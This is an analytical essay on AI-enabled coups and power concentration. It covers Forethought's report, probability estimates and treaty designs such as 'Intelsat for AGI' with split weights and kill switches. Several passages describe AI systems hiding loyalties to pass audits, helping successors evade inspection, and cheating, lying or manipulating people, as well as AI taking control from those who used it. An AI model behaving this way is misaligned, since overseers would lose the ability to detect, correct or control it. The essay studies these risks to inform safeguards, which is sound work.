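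*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need. The report considers AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, which could outdo the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and control robots that replace soldiers. The risk would come from AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

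### AI workforces loyal to one leader

A head of state whose soldiers were machines that obeyed only him would not need to persuade anyone to support him. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since there would be strong pressure to make military AI follow the law. But a leader could gain this control through steps that each look reasonable. The president is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so having military AI obey the president sounds natural. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the country is close to war and nobody wants to delay, so developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots later carry out some illegal orders.

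Better drafting would only partly solve this. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether those instructions are legal. A fully autonomous system would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that an order was lawful, and generals may not want to buy such a system. In a constitutional crisis, courts and officials may also disagree about what the law is.

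Civilian officials, like soldiers, can hinder a takeover by refusing to take part. Replacing the staff of an electoral commission with loyal AI would remove people who might refuse to falsify a result. Governments also have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences and leave allies alone.

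Such a ruler would also be harder to remove. Most dictators have to worry about the people closest to them. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues, for example, forced him out of the Soviet leadership in 1964. But a leader with a loyal AI workforce could dismiss even the allies who had helped him take power.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks it would most likely work for an executive at a leading AI project, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also secure its loyalty.

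Human conspirators have to recruit people who could report them, as the Free Officers, a secret group in the Egyptian army, did before overthrowing King Farouk in 1952. If each of 100 conspirators independently has a 1% chance of giving a plot away, the plot has only about a 37% chance of staying secret. An AI plot wouldn't need so many people, because an entire workforce could be copies of a few compromised systems. If AI systems already obey a chief executive and do most of the work of building their successors, he could also have them make each new generation loyal to him, until a later one was running parts of the army.

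When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote, researchers had already trained models to deceive users about their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would also have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Automating AI research would remove many of those colleagues. Detection methods should also improve, and their report doesn't claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than detecting one. A lot would depend on whether the auditors' AI was nearly as good as that of the company they were auditing.

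### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

If everyone had equally strong AI, a small group that tried to take over would face opponents as well equipped as itself. But Forethought expects access to strong AI to narrow, partly because there may be fewer leading projects. Training costs are rising, the first project to automate AI research could pull ahead, and a government might merge the others for security reasons.

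Access could also narrow inside each project. Employees can often use versions of a model with few safety restrictions, and the public gets a restricted version some months later. A company would have good reasons to keep both groups away from a system that could design new weapons, but its chief executive might insist on unrestricted use, and so might a head of state. Restricting access to guard against terrorists could therefore make it easier for insiders to carry out a coup.

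The people who still had access to the AI could use it to plan election campaigns and legal manoeuvres with more expert labour than all their opponents combined, or to hack into military systems that the army already relied on. They would not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

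A coup's success depends so much on what other forces do that plotters try to make it look inevitable. When four retired French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, conscripts with transistor radios heard President Charles de Gaulle denounce the generals, and many refused to follow the generals' orders. A group that controlled the AI that officers relied on for advice could use it to tell all of them at once that everyone else had accepted the coup.

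Forethought also considers a secret private army of robots. Private armies have usually been easy to see. The Nazi party's stormtroopers numbered about 400,000 in 1932, when the German government banned them for about two months. AI could greatly speed up the design work and remove human witnesses, but factories, raw materials and power supplies are hard to hide. A secret robot army seems the least convincing of the military routes unless a company already owned a huge robot industry it could convert, as Forethought's scenario assumes.

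### Capture without a coup

A few people might also take control without anything that looks like a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces people, votes and consumer choices would carry less weight, and companies that gained from the change could use their profits to influence politics and public opinion.

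Hadshar described a version of this to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In it, the United States still holds elections, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and don't object. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what the country invests in and shape what people believe. Formal control has not changed. Soldiers never receive an illegal order to refuse, and a court might have no case to decide.

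Kulveit and colleagues describe humans in general losing influence, possibly including the oligarchs, and do not predict that a small group will end up in charge. Their argument therefore explains why people would be easier to ignore, but it gives weaker support to the idea that a few individuals would gain the influence that everyone else lost.

### A 23% chance that fewer than 25 people take control

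*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, Forethought newsletter, November 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Such concentrated control would be a huge change from today, when no company earns as much as 1% of world output and no country earns more than a quarter, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

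nonplus divides the risk into routes, sets out in a table how each would happen and what stands in its way, and gives each a probability. The probabilities combine gut estimates with a simple model, and the inputs to the model are more detailed gut estimates. A model like this can keep one person's judgements consistent with each other, but it adds no evidence about whether they are right. nonplus also gives wide ranges.

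Heads of government play a part in most of the 23%. nonplus gives the highest probabilities to two routes. In one, an authoritarian state gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes through a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. An alliance removes that obstacle because the head of government, who should stop the company, is helping it. In return, the company provides AI that the state may not have.

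The autocratic route needs no coup, because the leaders already run their state. The Politburo that the Chinese Communist Party chose in 2022 had 24 members, so a world controlled by the Politburo would only just fall within the definition. AI could also make such leaders more secure at home. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that AI could greatly strengthen surveillance, censorship and crackdowns. Rules that stop an American president from misusing AI would not directly prevent this route, and could increase the risk if they slowed the United States down.

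Subtracting the 8% for company leaders acting alone leaves about 15% for everything else. The total is quite sensitive to both parts:

| Assumption | Company leaders alone | All other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus's estimate | 8% | 15% | 23% |
| Company leaders are twice as likely to get past their government | 16% | 15% | 31% |
| Governments always stop company leaders acting alone | 0% | 15% | 15% |
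| All other routes are half as likely | 8% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| All other routes are twice as likely | 8% | 30% | 38% |

These totals are simple sums, and the higher ones are probably slightly too high, because one group's success would usually prevent another's. Even so, someone who accepts the list of routes but doubts one or two of the judgements could easily arrive at 15% or 35%.

The assumptions behind the 23% estimate, that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, matter just as much. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of then being solved, would multiply 23% by 0.8 and 0.5 to get about 9%. The lower figure isn't reassuring, because in many of the remaining cases the AI itself might take control.

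The estimate and the 2025 report also aren't independent of each other. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* notes that Forethought does much of the work in this small field. The 23% is useful as a statement of what one informed person believes and why, but it is a weak basis for comparison with a risk that someone else estimated in a different way. The ranking of the routes seems more reliable than the total, because it depends on a plain fact about who commands the police and the army.

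### Rules on legitimate use

Forethought recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into model specifications and into their contracts with governments. AI should obey the law and refuse to bypass a project's security or give its successors hidden loyalties. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders might need approval from several officers, and judges might be able to veto them. Government AI should not serve the ruling party's interests.

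Such rules work only if the AI follows them under pressure, and clever users can still persuade models to break their rules. Much of the preparation for a coup also looks innocent. Lobbying is legal, and searching software for weaknesses is the first step in fixing them. Developers would therefore need to keep logs and look for patterns across many sessions. If the rules are too cautious, they will obstruct ordinary work and give an ambitious leader an excuse to scrap them.

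The report suggests that contracts could offer some protection, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. This looks optimistic after the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. The government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could sanction the company for insisting on them. A legislature could better protect such terms by making them law, because an official who broke them would then be defying the legislature as well as a contractor.

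### Audits for hidden loyalties

An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty needs to do much more than talk to the finished model, because the model could have learned to pass the auditor's tests. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code with a full history of changes. If a company refuses to give outsiders that much access, Forethought's second-best option is for an internal team to do the deeper audit. That is a serious weakness, because the internal team works for the main suspect, a senior executive.

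The timing of audits also matters. Suppose each audit has a 50% chance of catching a hidden loyalty, and auditors examine five generations of models. If the audits are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is about 97%. But if auditors miss the loyalty in the first generation, and those models help build the next, they can also help the new models pass their audit. Later audits may then add very little. An army that inspects AI systems only when it buys them could therefore start checking several generations too late.

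### Several independent suppliers

If an army bought AI from several companies, a hidden loyalty at one of them would affect only part of its forces. This requires several companies that have systems good enough to buy and are independent in practice. If all the contractors use the same AI to design their weapons, a single hidden loyalty or software flaw could still reach most of them.

Dividing the forces is not enough by itself to prevent a coup. Some past coups succeeded with a small part of the army, so half the robots might be enough if the other half had no orders to intervene. The uncompromised robots would need to be both able and instructed to defend the constitution.

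Having more suppliers can also weaken the rules on legitimate use. A government that dislikes one company's restrictions can buy from whichever company has the fewest. Minimum terms for every supplier would prevent this, but only a legislature or an agreement among the companies could set them.

### Access for courts and legislatures

Hadshar said in an 80,000 Hours interview that she was excited about giving several branches of government the best AI systems. A legislature with strong AI could find the clause that mattered in a president's emergency decrees within minutes. Judges could handle an urgent case much faster than they did the steel seizure case of 1952.

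Others need access to systems comparable to the president's at about the same time he gets them, with enough computing power to use them, because an older model might be no match for his. The system must also be honest with everyone, because an AI secretly loyal to the president could give his opponents bad advice. Shared access helps most while soldiers and officials, or AI systems bound by the law, are willing to act on what courts and legislatures decide, since even a court that reaches the right decision in an hour needs somebody to carry it out.

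A determined leader might remove any of these safeguards, but Forethought argues that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, so making it harder would prevent many attempts. This is persuasive, since a chief executive who has to deceive auditors, colleagues and a regulator must decide early to commit a serious crime. Forethought also argues that leaders have reason to support safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to take over. This reason was stronger in 2025 than it will be when one company or government can see that it is winning.

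### Would other people's AI prevent a takeover?

If strong AI spreads quickly, ordinary people could use it to defend themselves. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens' AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. This could help citizens resist a slow takeover that depends on misleading voters. The paper also describes a bad scenario that resembles George Orwell's *1984*.

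Rapid diffusion of AI protects less against people who keep the newest systems for themselves. When progress is slow, a public model a few months behind theirs may be good enough to expose a plot. In an intelligence explosion, the same delay would leave the public far behind, so rapid diffusion is a strong objection only if progress is gradual.

Rival companies would make it harder for one chief executive to take over. They could warn officials, sell the army an alternative and help examine a suspicious model. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous, but thinks the risk would still be serious with several. Competition does less to restrain a head of government, who can put pressure on several companies at once, as the US government did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. Most of nonplus's 23% involves heads of government, so competition mainly reduces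 the smaller part of the risk.

### Would institutions resist?

Established democracies have rarely had military coups or even attempts. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Yoon's failure shows that this protection can hold in a human army, even against an elected president, but it is little evidence of how an army would behave after AI had replaced most of its soldiers.

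Institutions would probably have their best chance to prevent a takeover while the army is still replacing soldiers with machines. Automating an army takes time, and until it is done a president still needs soldiers, budgets and contracts. A legislature has more support if it sets conditions when the army buys its first autonomous units, because by the time a president gives an illegal order, the forces carrying it out may no longer include anyone who could refuse. A war scare could rush the decision, which is a reason to agree on the conditions in peacetime.

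### Losing power to the AI

A leader who relies on AI to seize power may lose that power to the AI. Roman emperors had a similar problem with the Praetorian Guard, which murdered the emperor Pertinax in 193 and sold the throne to the highest bidder. Forethought accepts that if the AI used in a coup had hidden aims of its own, the coup's leaders might hold power only until the AI took over.

A cautious person planning to seize power with AI should worry that the AI might take over instead, and recent evidence makes that danger more credible. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

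But plotters are often not cautious, and an AI that hid its aims well would seem perfectly loyal. Buchanan thinks China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control AI, and others could make the same mistake. The risk that the AI might betray them could deter some plotters, but others would go ahead and fail in a way that helped nobody.

*New 80k problem profile* reports a complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AI seeking power, so observers would struggle to tell which was in charge. The distinction still matters for deciding whom to watch, because limits on a president's authority cannot restrain an AI that has stopped obeying the president. Audits help against both dangers, since methods that could reveal an AI's secret loyalty to a chief executive might also reveal aims that no human chose.

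## Control by several governments under a treaty

Only people inside a country can stop a head of government who controls its AI project, and AI may replace many of them. A treaty could also require the consent of other governments. MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, tentatively prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies to an American state project, regulated private companies or a project led by the United Nations. The strength of a treaty's check depends largely on how many decisions the partners actually share, and on whether the strongest partner could stop sharing them.

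### From the United Nations to CERN

The United States proposed similar international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which a UN authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The Americans would give up their bombs only once inspections and penalties were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, and the plan failed. A UN-led AGI project would have the best claim to represent humanity. But MacAskill thinks it would be less feasible than a smaller coalition, more likely to make concessions to authoritarian countries, and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

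CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, is a more successful precedent. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income but have one vote each. CERN publishes its results and does no military work, which suits particle physics much better than an AI system able to design weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes scholars who combine CERN with other models, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's climate panel. The agency and the panel inspect or assess what others do, so they offer little guidance on who should give orders to a jointly owned AI.

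In 2023 Jason Hausenloy and two colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. The proposal deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, alongside separate bodies for inspection and non-proliferation.

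Other proposed treaties would try to prevent superintelligence rather than have countries build it jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, and a technical body to maintain limits on AI research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a global AI project as one possible condition for ending such a ban, but warns that the project could become powerful relative to any single signatory.

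### How Intelsat was founded

MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a US proposal for a global system of communications satellites became an international organisation, Intelsat. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended the satellite system and a moon landing.

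The United States had the technology and money to build a global satellite communications system alone. But if the government had done nothing, the telephone company AT&T would probably have gained a monopoly, and its satellites would have served mainly rich countries. The government wanted to win over developing countries, and imposing a system on them would have been poor propaganda. In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of 15, to create a global system with other nations.

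American negotiators avoided the UN, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country, and instead dealt with the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but didn't have the technology. In August 1964, two years after Congress had acted, the governments signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat.

Members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their money and access to technical data. Their votes depended on how much they used the system, which Intelsat initially estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam also counted, which helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. New members could take at most 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Forethought says the United States was guaranteed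 at least 50.5%, but cutting 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%, so one of these figures must be slightly wrong.

The United States could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members, which meant persuading at least some Europeans. For budgets, launches and a few other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the United States could then go ahead without Europe if those three agreed. In practice, the members decided most things unanimously.

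The interim agreements also committed the members to negotiate permanent ones. The Europeans accepted a weak position partly because all sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would let Europe bargain for more later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and took management away from COMSAT. Intelsat had achieved global coverage by 1969, in time to broadcast that year's moon landing. It later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

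### How far the precedent carries over to AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar infer from this history that governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value, and that a leading country may choose to share it even when it could build it alone. They think weighted votes with supermajorities can leave the leader mostly in charge and still give its allies real influence. Starting with a few countries and temporary rules makes agreement faster. They don't claim that a joint AGI project is desirable overall.

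AGI would be much harder to share than satellites. Armed forces had their own classified satellites, so Intelsat could stay mostly commercial, but an AGI that ran a business could probably also plan a military campaign. However, the United States needs its allies more than it did in 1964. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips.

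The fall in the American share from 60% to 40% is the most encouraging part of this history, but it may be the hardest to repeat. Delay helped the allies in the 1960s, but it would hurt them if an intelligence explosion widened the American lead, because the promised renegotiation would begin when they had the least to offer. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing.

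### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

In January 2026 MacAskill turned the precedent into a detailed design with a draft treaty. The design would have nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other governments and very large companies could buy equity and join later. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to admit it, and he leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join later.

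The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he wants the project to be far enough ahead that it could pause for months at the most dangerous points.

Members would also give up rival training runs. Under Forethought's draft treaty, they could train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations only if the project approved and inspectors could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need nearly ten months to perform that many operations. The project could change the threshold, and would probably have to lower it as algorithms improved. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds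 every year, a run of about 10^26 operations would produce an equally capable model after two years.

Compliance with the ban would be hard to check in any country that wanted to cheat. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that adversaries will struggle to sustain an agreement if they can't verify that the other side is complying. It recommends that the US government start work on verification methods now, including monitoring devices built into chips.

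The treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's first agreements were. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. MacAskill and Hadshar want this delay because they think people will design a better system with more thought and help from advanced AI. But if capability doubled every three months, it would increase about a millionfold in those five years. A country that did well under the temporary rules would have little reason to replace them.

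### Working through the votes

Voting power in the project would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries "in good standing", meaning those that had kept to the training limit and not attacked members. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

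A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions would include choosing the company that builds the AGI, setting limits on its model specification, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

If all the equity carried votes, the United States could block any major decision but would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass one. The other eight founders together could supply 15. If any of them holding more than about a third of a point refused, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

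The result changes if companies buy the 23%, because their shares would carry no votes. Only 77 of the 100 points would then count, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or about 67.5%. This is just above two-thirds, so the weighted vote would no longer restrain the United States. The American share would reach two-thirds once holders without votes had 22 of the 23 points. The United States would presumably also have this control at the beginning, before anyone had bought the shares, when the project would choose its contractor and write the first specification.

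The 10% for countries in good standing might not carry votes either. The draft treaty describes influence over decisions as something that members get in addition to the benefits for non-members. If outsiders received equity without votes, the American share would be higher still:

| Whose equity carries votes | United States | Other eight founders | Countries in good standing | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
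| Everyone's | 52% | 15% | 10% | 23% |
| Everyone's except the buyers' | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13% | None |
| Founders' and buyers' | 57.8% | 16.7% | None | 25.6% |
| Founders' only | 77.6% | 22.4% | None | None |

In the second and fourth cases, only the founder rule constrains the United States. It would need five of the eight allies to agree, so any four could block it. If an American president asked for something abusive and each ally independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of at least four refusals would be about 64%. If each had a 30% chance, it would be about 19%. Several of these countries depend on American troops for their defence, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth. MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form their own coalition before approaching Washington, which would make them harder to pressure individually.

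MacAskill's summary of the design includes the founder rule, but his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore amend the treaty alone if it held 67.5%. Intelsat's rule was safer in this respect because it required a certain number of votes from other countries even if the American share rose.

### Split weights and shared kill switches

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so a president who lost a vote might send troops or officials to take over the data centres and continue the project alone. The design includes two technical protections against this.

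The first is to encrypt the model weights and divide them, or the key that unlocks them, among the founders. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method that hides the key as the point where a curve crosses an axis. Each founder receives a different point on the curve. Just as two points determine a straight line, six determine the curve used here. Any six founders could therefore combine their points to recover the key, while five would learn nothing about it.

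This arrangement protects a stored copy better than a model in use. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so troops who seized a working data centre might find them already decrypted. It may also alarm the United States, because six of its eight partners could unlock the weights without American consent.

The second protection is kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use to shut down the data centres. If any one government could do this alone, a mistake or a quarrel might stop the whole project. If each founder had a 2% chance per year of shutting it down by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year would be about 17%. Bostrom's cryptographic keys would avoid this by requiring several countries to act together, but the host could then keep the data centres running by winning over fewer of them.

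MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept such switches. Instead, each founder could own some of the project's chips and be able to destroy only its own. If the United States owned half, its partners could at most halve the project's computing power, which would slow an American takeover without preventing it. Neither version would help once the host had copied the weights to a data centre the others didn't know about.

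The United States has excluded a partner before. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. British scientists then worked at Los Alamos, the main bomb laboratory. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing, and Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it tested six years later, in 1952. A country shut out of a superintelligence project might not have that long to catch up.

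### Why the votes are fixed and most of the voters are democracies

With one vote per person, a country could gain power by increasing its population. Population growth is slow today, but Forethought points out that advanced AI might make it very fast, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. Fixing each country's votes would remove the incentive to grow. One vote per country would give about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, which would probably refuse to join. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want votes that are both weighted and fixed, but they admit that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations change.

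The proposed voting weights favor Americans from the start. The United States has about 340 million people and the eight other founders have about 420 million combined, but an American would have about four times as much voting power as the average citizen of the other founders. MacAskill justifies this on grounds of feasibility, because he thinks the likely alternative is an AGI that Americans control entirely.

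The case for a coalition of democracies also begins with feasibility, since a world democracy would require the United States to give up far more power. MacAskill and Hadshar's argument about orders of magnitude implies that including the rest of the world would add little moral diversity. They also worry about popular support for authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries that they cite, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, but only 31% did in the countries most likely to join the coalition. Answers about government at home are weak evidence of how a country would vote on an international board, though they may give some indication of the leaders it would choose.

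A better argument is that democracies in a coalition have reason to watch one another. Each would fear losing power to the others, and few of their leaders are likely to want a dictatorship, so they would probably demand checks before signing. These checks are weaker where the United States can decide alone, as it can on ordinary decisions under the January design. An American president with autocratic aims would not need a foreign partner's support for those decisions.

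### What non-members would receive

Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI and could trade in products made with it. They would also receive part of the profits and a promise of a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries that broke the training limit would lose all this and be shut out of AI-related trade. Sharing these benefits would be fairer than leaving outsiders with nothing, and it would give countries a reason not to steal the weights or race to build their own AGI.

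Half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. Suppose that every country qualified and the project distributed $1 trillion of profit a year. The first half would give each country about $260 million, which is roughly $26,000 per person in Tuvalu, with its population of about 10,000, and about 18 cents per person in India. The second half would add about $6 per person everywhere. Annual profits would have to reach around $100 trillion, not far below today's world output, for India's share to pass $600 per person.

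China's reserved equity would come to about 0.9% of the project, plus any equity it bought. In exchange, China would have to stop its own frontier training and trust a body in which its main rival had more than half the votes. It seems unlikely to accept unless it expects to lose the race badly. If China refuses, the project may intensify the race it was meant to end.

Members would decide who was in good standing, which counts as a major decision. In the cases where the United States had two-thirds of the votes, it could remove a country's benefits with the support of five allies, or alone under the draft treaty's wording. The outsiders would have no vote that could stop this.

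### The case against a joint project

Most of humanity would have almost no say, since the nine founding countries have only about 9% of the world's people. MacAskill calls the arrangement unrepresentative and unjust to most people elsewhere, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the coalition to an American project. It is a weaker argument for preferring the coalition to several competing countries, because outsiders would find it harder to resist a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain.

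A project with nine governments could also be slow and badly run. It might fall behind a competitor, or its officials might fail to respond in time to a dangerous model. The weighted votes limit delays by letting Washington settle ordinary matters quickly, but they also give the allies less control. Speed and shared control conflict throughout the design, and MacAskill mostly reserves shared control for decisions that are hard to reverse.

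Involving more governments also means more people who might leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, came to Los Alamos with the British team. The Five Eyes countries have shared intelligence for decades, but the other four founders are not members. Splitting the weights would make it harder to steal a complete model, but it would do less to protect research ideas, which a spy can memorize.

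The United States may refuse to take part in a joint project. MacAskill's case for joining is that the country would still be mostly in charge, and would get first claim on the best chips, access to foreign researchers and help with costs. If, as he expects, the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, sharing the cost could save the United States hundreds of billions of dollars. American leaders might value sole control more than that if they thought superintelligence was close, but their allies would then have far more reason to threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build their own AGI.

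MacAskill has become more hesitant about a joint project since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to solve alignment. If he is right, there is less need for one project with a monopoly, and the risk that it would concentrate power becomes harder to justify.

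### Where governments and company leaders stood in late 2026

In June, American restrictions on new models showed other countries how little control they had. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the limits appeared to surprise governments that rely on American AI, and that the European Union held talks with Washington about access. In MacAskill's design for a joint project, deploying a model counts as a major decision, so allies with votes could at least have opposed such restrictions.

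Company leaders have mostly proposed international oversight of private AI. In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a watchdog of independent experts that would test leading models for up to 30 days before release. It would be funded by AI companies and could coordinate a slowdown in an emergency. Altman called the plan thoughtful, and had earlier suggested an American-led international group to set safety standards. By August Hassabis had stepped back from running DeepMind day to day and was pressing for independent oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026). His watchdog would give governments much less control than Intelsat for AGI, because the companies would still own the models and write their specifications.

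Amodei has gone furthest towards accepting joint control. In the September interview in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said it had always been strange that a private company was building this technology, and that he was uncomfortable with it. Asked whether he would give it up to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments." But he then said he didn't know about "handing over" and spoke of oversight or "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments.

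Amodei has said in public that he is open to sharing control, which could mean anything from inspections to a board that could overrule him on Claude's constitution. *Obsolete* doubts that he would ever accept a fully subordinate position to any combination of governments. It also objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AGI at all, which neither Amodei's remarks nor MacAskill's treaty would put to a vote. The remarks are still significant because a joint project would need a company to do the work, and Amodei heads a leading one. He opposes a complete ban on superintelligence but would like countries to agree on a speed limit for AI progress. He cited nuclear arms agreements as a possible model and said he didn't know whether such a limit was possible.

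The United States and China are discussing much narrower measures. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The channel could help one government reassure the other that a runaway AI agent was not a deliberate attack, but it would give neither any say over the other's models. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, as calling an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

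When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and argued that American laboratories must keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

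## A company open to investors from every country

In Bostrom's 2025 "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI under national regulation and sell shares to people, pension funds, charities and governments anywhere. The host government would promise not to expropriate these investors. This would give foreigners a stake without a treaty for a joint AGI project, which could take years to negotiate.

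Bostrom says today's arrangements roughly match the model, since private companies already build frontier AI and investors can buy into several of them. He isn't strongly committed to the model and wants people to be able to compare it with AGI versions of the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat. Its supporters would try to widen foreign ownership and would oppose moves away from the model, above all nationalisation.

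### How the company would work

In the fullest version, the United States hosts a single publicly traded "AGI Corp". Even rival governments and their citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Friendly governments might help the company gain a long lead by subsidising it or keeping advanced chips from its competitors, and the United States could waive its antitrust laws to let the company buy those competitors. Some of its data centres would be abroad, so the US government could seize only part of the company.

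Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. A single company could pause at a dangerous moment without a competitor overtaking it, but it would also be much closer to becoming a dominant power. If there were several, investors could buy shares in all of them and profit whichever one won.

Bostrom wants rich and powerful people in many countries to own shares, because they would then have a personal reason to oppose expropriation. Multinational companies already do something similar when they bring in prominent local families as co-investors in expensive projects in countries with weak courts. Bostrom also hopes that a rival government with a stake in the leader's profits would race less hard, though he accepts that the stakes available today would not persuade a government to give up its own AI programme.

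### Why property law might hold better than a treaty

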